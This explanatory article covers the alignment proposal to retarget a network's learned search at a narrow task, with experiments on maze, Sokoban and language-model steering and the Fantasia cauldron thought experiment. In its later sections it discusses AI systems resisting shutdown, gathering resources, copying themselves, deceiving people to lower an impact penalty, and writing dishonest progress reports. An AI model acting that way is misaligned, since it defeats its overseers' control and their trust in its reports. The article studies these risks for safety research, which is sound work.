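# Aiming an AI's internal search at a narrow task

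## What it means to aim a learned search at a narrow task

Retargeting the search is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It rests on the idea that a trained neural network may contain a general planning process that can work towards many different goals. If researchers could find that process, they could change its goal by editing the network's internals, without new instructions or further training. Most discussion of the idea assumes a very broad goal, such as human values or obedience to a user, but the goal could also be narrow, like solving a single engineering problem or carrying out a limited programme of research.

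Nobody has yet retargeted a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The work so far consists of a conceptual argument and some experiments on small networks, one of which solves mazes.

### Search, and learned search

Route-finding is a simple example of search. A program that looks for the shortest drive between two towns cannot check every route, because the number of routes multiplies at each junction. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for the problem, works outwards from the start and gives each place it reaches a score:

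score = distance driven so far + estimated distance still to go

The program then continues from the place with the lowest score, which is the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Suppose one road leads after 40 km to a town 100 km from the destination in a straight line, and another leads after 30 km to a town 130 km away. The scores are 140 and 160, so the program continues from the first town, although the second is closer to the start.

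The straight-line estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves the program from exploring unpromising roads. Relaxation is a general way to produce such rules. It involves dropping some of the problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the full one. Here, the dropped constraint is that cars have to stay on roads.

The destination is an input to the route planner, so a user who types in another town gets another route from the same map and procedure. A planner can also break a long journey into shorter ones. While planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may look for a good route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination.

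Programmers wrote A* by hand, but the procedures inside a neural network come from training. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well, and whatever procedure achieves this is kept. A learned search is a procedure produced this way that generates and compares plans for reaching a goal, called its target. It uses a world-model instead of a road map. The world-model is the network's internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action.

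The reason to expect a network to learn a search is that its capacity is limited, and one general planner takes up less of it than separate solutions to the many different problems it is trained on. Splitting problems into subproblems also favours generality, since each subproblem introduces a new goal. This argument is about what training tends to favour, and experts disagree about how strong it is.

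### Wentworth's proposal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed that people who described elaborate alignment schemes often added that everything would work better with good interpretability tools, which are used to find out what happens inside a network. He asked what one could do with very good tools and no elaborate scheme.

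His answer needs two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. If so, the network will have a usable concept of whatever its developers want it to aim for. The other is that training has produced a general search whose target someone can change. Given both, the procedure has three steps:

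1. Find the network's internal concept of the desired target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve that concept.

If aiming the search worked, developers would set the system's goal themselves. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the danger that a system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would still face the outer alignment problem, which is to choose a goal whose pursuit turns out well.

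Wentworth acknowledged that the first step would probably involve composing the target in the network's internal vocabulary more than picking out an existing concept. Developers might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, to avoid ending up with a finished system that had the wrong goal. He worried more about robustness. Someone still has to pick the right target, and he expected that giving a slightly wrong one to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would be fatal. He therefore wanted a target that would not lead to disaster if it was slightly wrong, and thought the method better suited to moderately intelligent systems. He also wanted a system competent enough to keep its target when its understanding of the world changes.

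How wrong is "slightly wrong"? Wentworth came back to this in *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly accounts of his research strategy, where he argued that a small error does little harm provided it is small everywhere. Write U(x) for how good a plan x really is, and V(x) for its score under the target, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is really best. Then

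U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

so the chosen plan falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. The harm comes from a target that is accurate for familiar plans and badly off for unfamiliar ones. Wentworth's illustration is the Soviet nail factory: planners who counted nails got thumbtacks, and planners who weighed them got useless lumps of metal. A strong search examines a great many unfamiliar plans and selects whichever scores highest, so it will often settle on a plan that the target overrates. This applies to a narrow target as much as to a broad one. "Design a working pump" has to rank every plan sensibly, including plans that no engineer would have thought to rule out.

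The tools are also far from what the proposal needs. Thane Ruthenis (2023) pointed out in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that when researchers use ROME, a technique for editing single facts in a language model, to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model then talks about the tower as if it stood there, but doesn't mention it when the conversation is about Rome. Likewise, an edit to facts about cheese doesn't carry over to particular cheeses. A target written this way might be present in one line of reasoning and missing from the next. Wentworth's diagnosis in *The Plan* was that interpretability researchers treat a convenient unit, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, as the unit of meaning, and then find that each one stands for several unrelated things. Two years later, in *The Plan* (2025), he still intended to use retargeting and still saw the theory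 of abstraction as his bottleneck. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that this whole research area has between one and ten full-time researchers.

### Does the search do the work, or the heuristics?

The best-known objection came from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, in the comments on Wentworth's post. He thought retargeting was an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He argued that expecting one assumes something very specific about how intelligence works, without much evidence. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in producing that shortlist, and changing the goal used in the final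 comparison would not change which plans are on it.

He also had the practical complaint that retargeting gains nothing from poor interpretability tools, while some rival schemes still do. In debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, a debater could point to suspicious activity in its opponent's network even if nobody can fully decode that activity.

Another commenter in the same thread made the point about heuristics using Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines search with highly specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its owner wanted it instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board, the search would carry over easily, but the methods for judging winning moves would not, and the stored table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding replacements would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter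 concluded that a system retargeted at human values would lose out to systems with heuristics made for their goals, and compared the likely gap to that between modern deep learning and an older generation of methods.

Wentworth replied to Shah that search need not mean trying plans one by one, and that a general search can make its own heuristics. Relaxation generates them automatically for any new destination. He added that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is as useful for a trip to Seattle as for one to San Diego.

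How much the chess example weakens this idea depends on how the system acquired its skill. Stockfish has only ever had one goal, so its developers had no reason to choose heuristics that would serve another. A network trained on thousands of different tasks is in a different position. One commenter in the thread replied that a system too specialised to switch tasks would not be generally intelligent, and so would not be the main source of danger. The commenter who had raised Stockfish answered that general ability is still uneven, as it is in people, who are far better at some tasks than at others.

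The objection seems weaker against some narrow targets than against human values. A network trained heavily on proofs or engineering already has many of the heuristics it needs for those targets. No network has had comparable practice at bringing about "what humans value" over the long run. This is an inference from the exchange that nobody in the thread drew.

### Only the outermost call changes

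Shah and Wentworth then found that they had been picturing different kinds of network. Shah described two. In the first, the whole network amounts to a search with a single built-in goal. He saw no reason for such a network to stay general, because training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the second, the network contains a search routine that another part calls to solve one subproblem after another. Wentworth had roughly the second in mind, with much of the splitting into subproblems happening inside the search itself.

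That left Shah puzzled about which goal developers should replace if the search receives a new one every moment. Wentworth's answer was the goal of the "outermost call", meaning the top-level run of the search, which sets subproblems for further runs. Developers would fix that goal and leave the others free.

In the driving example, a driver bound for Seattle must also find the car keys, a petrol station and somewhere to sleep. If each of those searches had "reach Seattle" as its goal, the driver could not solve any of them separately, and planning would fail. So the inner runs need to accept whatever subproblem the outer run produces.

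Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a learned program and agreed that his argument about heuristics did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be tuned closely to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. He also wondered where the concepts would be in such a design.

He had also asked whether retargeting would work on an adult human, given full knowledge of the brain and the power to edit it, and he expected that it wouldn't. Wentworth expected that it basically would, since people already take on all kinds of jobs and work out how to do them. But Wentworth thought the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because most people act out of habit most of the time, whereas someone with a hardwired target would pursue it and its subgoals single-mindedly.

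The edit narrows the top-level goal but places no limit on the subproblems. If the best way to finish a proof were to obtain more computing power first, obtaining it would be an ordinary subproblem for the search.

### The usual targets, and the case for a narrow one

Wentworth named four candidates in 2022 and left the choice open.

- Human values. The search would look for plans that bring about what people value. Ruthenis thinks any system that models people may well have a concept of this, but doubts that human values are coherent enough for the concept to mean anything definite.
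- Corrigibility, which is roughly a disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge. It might be a natural concept in its own right, or it might be an arbitrary collection of restrictions, which would be much harder to point at.
- User intention, meaning what the person giving an instruction intends by it. Ruthenis regards a close relative, "Do What I Mean", as almost certainly feasible once researchers can translate between human concepts and a network's, and as potentially dangerous, because it aligns the system to whoever gives the orders.
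- Imitation of humans, where the search looks for what a human would do. Wentworth guessed that this and user intention would be easier to express in a network's internal vocabulary than human values.

Shallow Review also describes the method with a broad target. The method is to find the parts of an AI that act like a goal and replace them with "user values". A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* objected to putting off the choice of target. The commenter argued that ideas such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, in which case an AI would have no natural concept to point to, and urged Wentworth to think far more concretely about the goal.

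A separate line of work makes the case for narrow targets. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, argued that a system built for tasks of limited scope can be safer than one that acts autonomously in the world, because it may need only limited material and intellectual powers. People who favour such systems add that developers have to specify only the task and enough about side effects to keep the damage small, rather than the whole of human values. They also argue that the system can ask people questions while it works, and that a limited job ends, so the system can stop and people can review what it did before giving it another.

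Success at a narrow task should also be easier to recognise, since an engineer can test a pump but not whether a future fulfils human values. That advantage varies with the task. Wentworth himself expects that people who hand research to AI systems will mostly be limited by their own understanding, because they have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

No full published proposal appears to combine this case with retargeting. Yudkowsky wrote five years before Wentworth's post, and none of Wentworth's four candidates is a narrow task. The two ideas are also in some tension. Yudkowsky summed up the limited approach as "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure the search returns the right answer, whereas retargeting runs the search at full power and relies on the target.

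### Bounded tasks, instrumental goals and two questions

A narrow target covers a limited kind of work, but it isn't necessarily bounded. For example, "prove as many theorems as possible" is limited to one subject but has no end point.

Yudkowsky defines a stricter notion, the "Task", in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A goal is a Task, or bounded task, if a system can satisfy it as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails on every count, because it covers all of space and all future time, and more effort always yields more paperclips. Because the definition requires satisfying the goal "as fully as possible", a goal doesn't qualify if further effort could still gain something after a modest effort has produced a result most people would call finished. Yudkowsky's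 example of an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron fails for this reason.

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues only because it helps with another goal. Getting petrol is an instrumental goal on a drive to Seattle. Some instrumental goals, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, help with almost any other goal. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky listed it as an obstacle to limited systems because gaining more powers is useful at so many points in so many plans that developers would have to prevent it in many places.

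Wentworth's defence of retargeting makes this obstacle harder to dismiss. He argued that heuristics carry over from one goal to another, and suggested that instrumentally convergent subgoals could themselves be such heuristics, useful in a given environment whatever the goal. If he is right, the same carry-over that would let retargeting work would also preserve whatever habits of acquiring resources the search learned on its old tasks, even though a narrow target should make them unnecessary.

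The first question for the following cases is therefore whether gathering resources is still worthwhile when the target is narrow. A small task might need so little that extra computing power or money adds nothing, or a strong search might always find a use for more, if only to make success slightly more likely.

The second question is whether the task can stay bounded while the search runs at full strength. Developers could weaken the search with mild optimization, which covers any rule for choosing plans that stops short of seeking the best-scoring one. Or they could keep the search at full strength and impose a hard bound, which is a limit on the system's domain, running time or output. The eight cases supply very different kinds of evidence. Some are thought experiments and some are theorems. The maze-solving case is an experiment on a real but tiny network. The AI agents of 2026 are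 powerful systems, but people only gave them instructions and did not edit their internal goals.

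## A maze-solving network given a new destination

The last step of Wentworth's procedure is to point a network's search at a new target. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did something close to this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a small network that solves mazes. They changed one number inside the network as it ran, and the network often moved towards the square that number stood for, which is a very narrow target.

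### How the network was trained

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier study. It has 3.5 million adjustable weights and takes in a small picture of a maze with a piece of cheese in it. At each step it gives a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to standing still. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run.

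In all of those mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the top-right corner earned nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the corner instead, and sometimes reached neither. Heading for the corner instead of the cheese is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system, under conditions that differ from training, competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

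Mini and colleagues studied what predicted whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used 5,239 runs in which the routes to the two split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of these runs, while a statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4%. The distances were the number of steps from the split to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the network was to go to the cheese.

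A planner looking for the shortest route should ignore straight-line distance from the split, because the walls determine the route's length. The researchers were less confident that this distance affects the network than that the number of steps does, but the effect suggests that the network is drawn to cheese partly because it is close in the picture. They did not show that the network generates and compares routes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about editing a destination but weaker evidence about editing a learned search.

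### Editing the destination

Halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes) form 128 grids called channels. Each channel is a rough 16 × 16 map of the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in all. The researchers moved the cheese around, inspected the channels by eye, and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations from a different maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

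The simplest edit used only channel 55. The researchers picked a square, found the matching activation and set it to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The network then often went to the chosen area instead of the cheese. The edit didn't always work, just as the unedited network doesn't always go to the cheese.

They measured success with a "normalized path probability". These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path to any square. If the network gives probability p₁ to the correct first move, p₂ to the correct second move, and so on for n moves, the score is

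P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root makes long and short paths comparable. With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a weaker edit to all 11 channels.

These scores are not arrival rates. If every correct move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete the path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), although it might still arrive after a detour. The average also combines squares that are easy to steer the network to with squares that are very hard.

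The network starts at the bottom left and usually goes to the top right. The score fell substantially as the chosen square got further from that route, and it also fell in larger mazes. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the network still usually went to the top right. At every distance, the edits raised the score above the unedited network's score for the same square, which was low for distant squares.

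Researchers also edited the network by adding or subtracting vectors, which here are whole sets of activations. A "cheese vector" is the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations with the cheese removed. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did nothing. A "top-right vector" came from comparing a maze with a version whose path reaches further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

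### Several goals in several places

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's goals were redundant, distributed and dependent on context. The position of the cheese appears in 11 channels, and editing many of them worked better than making a stronger edit to one. Even editing all 11 worked less well than putting cheese on the chosen square, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The layout of the maze determines whether the network heads for the cheese or the corner.

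This is messier than Wentworth's picture of an outermost call with one target that developers can replace. The researchers added a destination, but the network still tended toward the corner and often went there instead. If a system had a narrow target in some of its channels and kept an older, broader goal in the others, that would be a serious problem, because the case for its safety assumes that it pursues only the narrow target.

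The maze has nothing in it to gather, so the experiment cannot show whether a narrow target makes resources worth having.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

Stronger evidence of planning came in 2025 from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with no built-in planner or model of the game. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together these predictions traced a plan. Parts of the plan grew forwards from the boxes and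 backwards from the marked squares, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

The researchers then edited the plans in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. They added vectors that marked the short route as "never used" and pointed the first step along the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the player had to take the long route and 200 in which a box did. As a check, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

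| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These success rates are high, but the edits changed only the route. The network still pursued its goal of getting every box onto a marked square, but by a worse path. In Wentworth's terms, the researchers edited something below the outermost call.

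Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store the plan. A high value in one of these channels can mean, for example, that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Writing new values into the channels for box movements produced a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time.

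The plan begins as short path segments next to the boxes and the marked squares. The network's weights extend these segments one square at a time. Walls create negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This process also counts as learned search, and it doesn't list complete plans one by one, which supports part of Wentworth's reply to Shah.

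The network takes its destination from the marked squares on the board, so the destination would be a natural place to attempt retargeting. Its preference for short paths is harder to change. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the channels that store the plan do not record path length. The search tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a marked square sooner. The preference therefore comes from how the search runs, and replacing the target would not remove it. The same could be true of a habit of acquiring resources, although Sokoban offers no way to test that.

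### Replacing planned words and concepts

In a language model, the nearest equivalent of a destination is a word the model will write later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described one example, in which the model had to rhyme with "grab it". Rhyming words were already active at the line break, and the model built its next line to end in "rabbit". Changing the planned word led to a different poem, as The Decoder reported.

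*What's the plan?* (2026) later tested whether other models do this, using rhymes and simple questions on 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Adding the average difference in activations between two sets of examples changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, such as the "an" before "elephant".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found less encouraging results in three families of models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more easily in larger models. But when the researchers replaced the activations there, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them. The two studies may be compatible, since a strong enough intervention can change a model's output even at a point the model does not normally rely on. Retargeting a search requires finding the representation that the search uses, and a probe alone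 cannot identify it.

The most detailed experiments are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to write it, now or later. They could then swap two concepts without changing the rest of the activity. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

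In one test, the model was completing a couplet and had planned to end on "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another, the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, though neither word appeared in the question. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

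Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly active. Of 192 trials that swapped countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The swaps did not change some of the model's behaviour. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that these representations control deliberate reasoning but not more automatic processing. A target written into them might therefore direct a system's explicit planning without changing its automatic behaviour.

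Each of these swaps changed one step on the way to a model's answer without replacing the model's overall goal. The model was still responding to the same prompt.

### Which targets can a network represent?

In every edit that worked, researchers strengthened something the network could already represent. The maze network had a grid position for each area of the maze, the Sokoban networks had values for each direction of movement, and the language models had a direction for each common word.

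"A correct solution to this research problem" is a different kind of target from a destination in a maze. If nobody has solved the problem, the network has no representation of the answer to amplify. Developers would have to write into the network a condition that the answer must meet, and the search would have to find something that meets it. The experiments suggest what this would require, but none of the papers states it.

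The network would need to represent the whole condition, including how its parts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles this badly. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model relates them, and it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words. Turning up "correct", "solution" and the name of a problem might make a model look for a solution, or might equally make it write as if it already had one. The researchers think models may have structure that their method misses, and they have begun to extend the method to phrases.

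The search would also have to keep using the condition for the whole job. Mini and colleagues applied their edit each time the maze network chose a move, and the Sokoban researchers repeated part of theirs at every step. These runs were short, and the meaning of the target never changed. A research project is much longer, so Wentworth's worry that the system's understanding may change is more pressing.

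None of these experiments tried this kind of target. Two results in Gurnee and colleagues' paper come closest. In one, a model choosing between two options had decided either to repeat its last choice or to switch. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice in both directions, so an edit can replace a simple strategy as well as an object or a place.

The other result concerns honesty, a standard that an answer has to meet. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, the model's average score for its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. A standard can therefore have an internal representation that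 affects a model's work, although here the representation came from training and the edit only removed it.

Developers would also have to check that they had found the right condition. A network trained on graded research may represent "correct" and "likely to satisfy the grader" separately, or it may represent only the second. The two would match on nearly all of its training problems, as the cheese and the corner did in the maze. Mini and colleagues could tell the cheese and the corner apart by moving the cheese. The equivalent for research would be a set of problems where graders accept an answer that the experimenters know is wrong.

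## Filling a cauldron: why a completed task still rewards more effort

If developers could write exactly the condition they had in mind into a network, even a very simple condition might cause trouble, because a strong search can still favor more work after the job is finished.

The standard illustration comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align very capable AI systems, turned the scene into a thought experiment. Nate Soares presented it at Google in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, and Yudkowsky presented it at Stanford in *AI Alignment*. The argument works out what would follow if a search had certain properties. It doesn't establish whether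 a trained network would have them.

### A score of one or zero

In the Google talk, Mickey writes a program that gives each outcome a score:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full
U = 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program predicts the score that would result from each action the broom could take, then picks an action with a relatively high predicted score. The score is the target, and the search consists of predicting and comparing scores.

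Soares identified two mistakes in this program. One is that the score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. A fuller version might subtract 10 points for a flooded workshop, add 0.2 if the result is funny and subtract a million if someone dies. Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The amount of water on the floor is one of those other variables, and every narrow target leaves out some like it.

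The other mistake concerns uncertainty. The broom cannot know in advance what score an action will earn, so it compares actions by their expected score, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

E[U] = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Maximizing the expected score therefore means maximizing the probability of a full cauldron. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides on the same argument, Soares wrote this as an inequality: a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected score than a 99.9% chance.

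Even after the cauldron looks full, the broom can still gain by raising the probability that it is full. This is easy to miss because the score can never exceed 1 and Mickey awards no extra points for extra water. The probability can keep rising towards 1 without reaching it, because a system that reasons well about evidence will not be completely certain of any fact about the physical world. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory might contain a false record of what it has done.

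### What one more bucket is worth

As an invented example, suppose the cauldron looks full, the broom's remaining doubt is 0.1% (0.001), and each extra bucket halves that doubt. The last column of the table shows what happens if Mickey subtracts 0.0001 points from the broom's score for each bucket.

| Extra bucket | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected score | Gain after paying 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
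| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | +0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | +0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.000125 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

If pouring a bucket carries no penalty, the broom should pour every bucket it can. Ten extra buckets reduce its doubt that the cauldron is full to about one in a million, and an eleventh still raises its expected score slightly. All the possible gains total only 0.001 points, but the broom has no other use for its time, so it keeps pouring for even the smallest gain.

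The example assumes that more water always helps, but another bucket can't resolve doubts about whether the camera is faulty. For that, the broom would need something like a second camera or more computing power to check its records. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used the film's crowd of extra brooms to make the same point. Nobody told the first broom to multiply, but extra brooms make it slightly more likely that the cauldron will be full if something happens to the original. Gathering resources can therefore be worthwhile even for a task this small.

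The argument assumes that the search acts on very small differences. Soares called the selection step "sorta-argmax" because no real system has time to find the best action. A trained network's estimates may be too rough to tell a 99.99% chance from a 99.999% chance, in which case continuing to pour would look no better than stopping. That might well prevent a flood in practice, although the score still wouldn't favour the smaller plan. The limit would also be accidental, and would weaken as the system's estimates improved.

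It also assumes that a capable system will behave as though it were maximizing an expected score. Yudkowsky defended this with the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and so keeps paying for rides around the same circle. He argued that a system advanced enough to avoid such waste will act as if it had a consistent score. This supports analysing the broom in terms of expected scores, but it doesn't determine which score the broom has. A system that also gives some weight to saving effort is just as consistent, so developers can include effort in the target.

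### Putting a price on effort

With a penalty of 0.0001 points per bucket, the broom stops after three extra buckets, when it is 99.9875% confident that the cauldron is full. The search is as strong as before and still picks the highest-scoring plan, but that plan is now a short one.

The right penalty per bucket depends on the job. At 0.001 points per bucket, the broom would not pour even the first extra bucket. At 0.0001 points, it would use up to 10,000 buckets to turn certain failure into certain success, because success is worth a whole point. If it found a crack with a 10% chance of draining the cauldron, it would use up to 1,000 buckets to remove the danger. The penalty makes the effort finite, but the effort can still be large when the job seems at risk.

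A more serious weakness is that the penalty applies only to buckets. After three buckets, a 0.000125 chance remains that the cauldron isn't full. Suppose that locking the workshop door, so that nobody can tip out the water, would reduce this by 0.00005. Locking the door uses no buckets, so it incurs no penalty, and the broom does it. If the penalty covers only the water that the original broom pours, the broom can also build a second one to pour without penalty. A full-strength search examines many possible actions and will tend to settle on whichever useful ones Mickey forgot to penalize.

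The obvious remedy is to penalize every change the system makes to the world, but Yudkowsky showed in the Stanford talk published by MIRI that such a penalty is hard to define. He considered subtracting an "impact" term from the broom's score. One definition of impact counts how many parts of the system's world-model an action disturbs. This works while the model is crude, but fails once the system learns that everything it moves exerts a gravitational pull on everything else. Moving a hand accelerates the Moon, though by only about 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action then disturbs everything and carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer discourages any of them.

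He then tried measuring how far things end up from where they would have been if the system had done nothing:

penalty = Σ |xᵢ(action) − xᵢ(nothing)|

Here xᵢ is a quantity in the system's world-model, and the sum covers all such quantities. This penalty has several problems. A system that cured cancer would have reason to make sure the patients still died, because that would keep the death statistics where they would otherwise have been. The weather is chaotic, so any action may change where every air molecule is a year later, and deliberately rearranging the atmosphere would add little to the penalty. A system could also lower its penalty by making it look as though it had done nothing, which might involve deceiving people.

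The gravity example illustrates Wentworth's worry about targets that stop making sense when a system's understanding changes. A penalty on buckets is much easier to write, but it covers much less.

### Adding a deadline

Mickey's score does not specify when the cauldron has to be full, or for how long. If it has to stay full, the broom must protect it against leaks and evaporation indefinitely, and elaborate preparations such as digging a reservoir could eventually become worthwhile. In his encyclopedia entry on bounded tasks, Yudkowsky therefore considers a broom that has to finish by 1 pm.

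If all that counts is whether the cauldron is full at 1 pm, the broom has no reason to start anything that will only help later, such as digging a reservoir that takes a month. The deadline therefore limits resource gathering without requiring a definition of impact. How much it limits a system depends on what that system can do in the time available. A broom with a bucket can do little in an hour, but a fast computer system with an internet connection could do a great deal.

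Before 1 pm, the broom still can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so if effort carries no penalty, it should spend every spare minute pouring water or checking its work. It can't be certain of the time either. Suppose its clock shows 1:05 pm, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the clock is fast and the deadline has not passed. One more bucket is then worth a ten-thousandth of what it would have been worth before the deadline. The broom would stop if effort carried the penalty from the table, but would carry on if there were no penalty.

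The deadline also does not limit what the broom leaves behind. If the surest way to have a full cauldron at 1 pm is to divert a river through the workshop, the broom has no reason to plan to divert it back, because a flood at 2 pm does not lower the score. Any extra brooms may also keep running unless their own instructions include stopping. Yudkowsky pointed out that the score does not rule out a broom that destroys the world after 1 pm. To prevent such effects, developers would have to include them in the target, which brings back the problem of defining impact.

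### Why being switched off early lowers the score

If the cauldron is still empty at noon, the broom might have a 99.9% chance of filling it by 1 pm if it keeps running, and no chance if someone switches it off. Staying on is therefore worth 0.999 points, about 2,000 times as much as the first extra bucket in the table. Soares used an example from Russell to explain that a machine can have this incentive without fearing death. A robot sent to buy milk will take the safer of two roads because it can't bring back the milk if it's destroyed on the way.

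A bounded target weakens the broom's reason to resist being switched off, but mostly after the work is done. Once the cauldron is full and the broom has poured three extra buckets, staying on can add at most the remaining 0.000125 points. People are more likely to need to switch the broom off halfway through, when they notice that something is going wrong.

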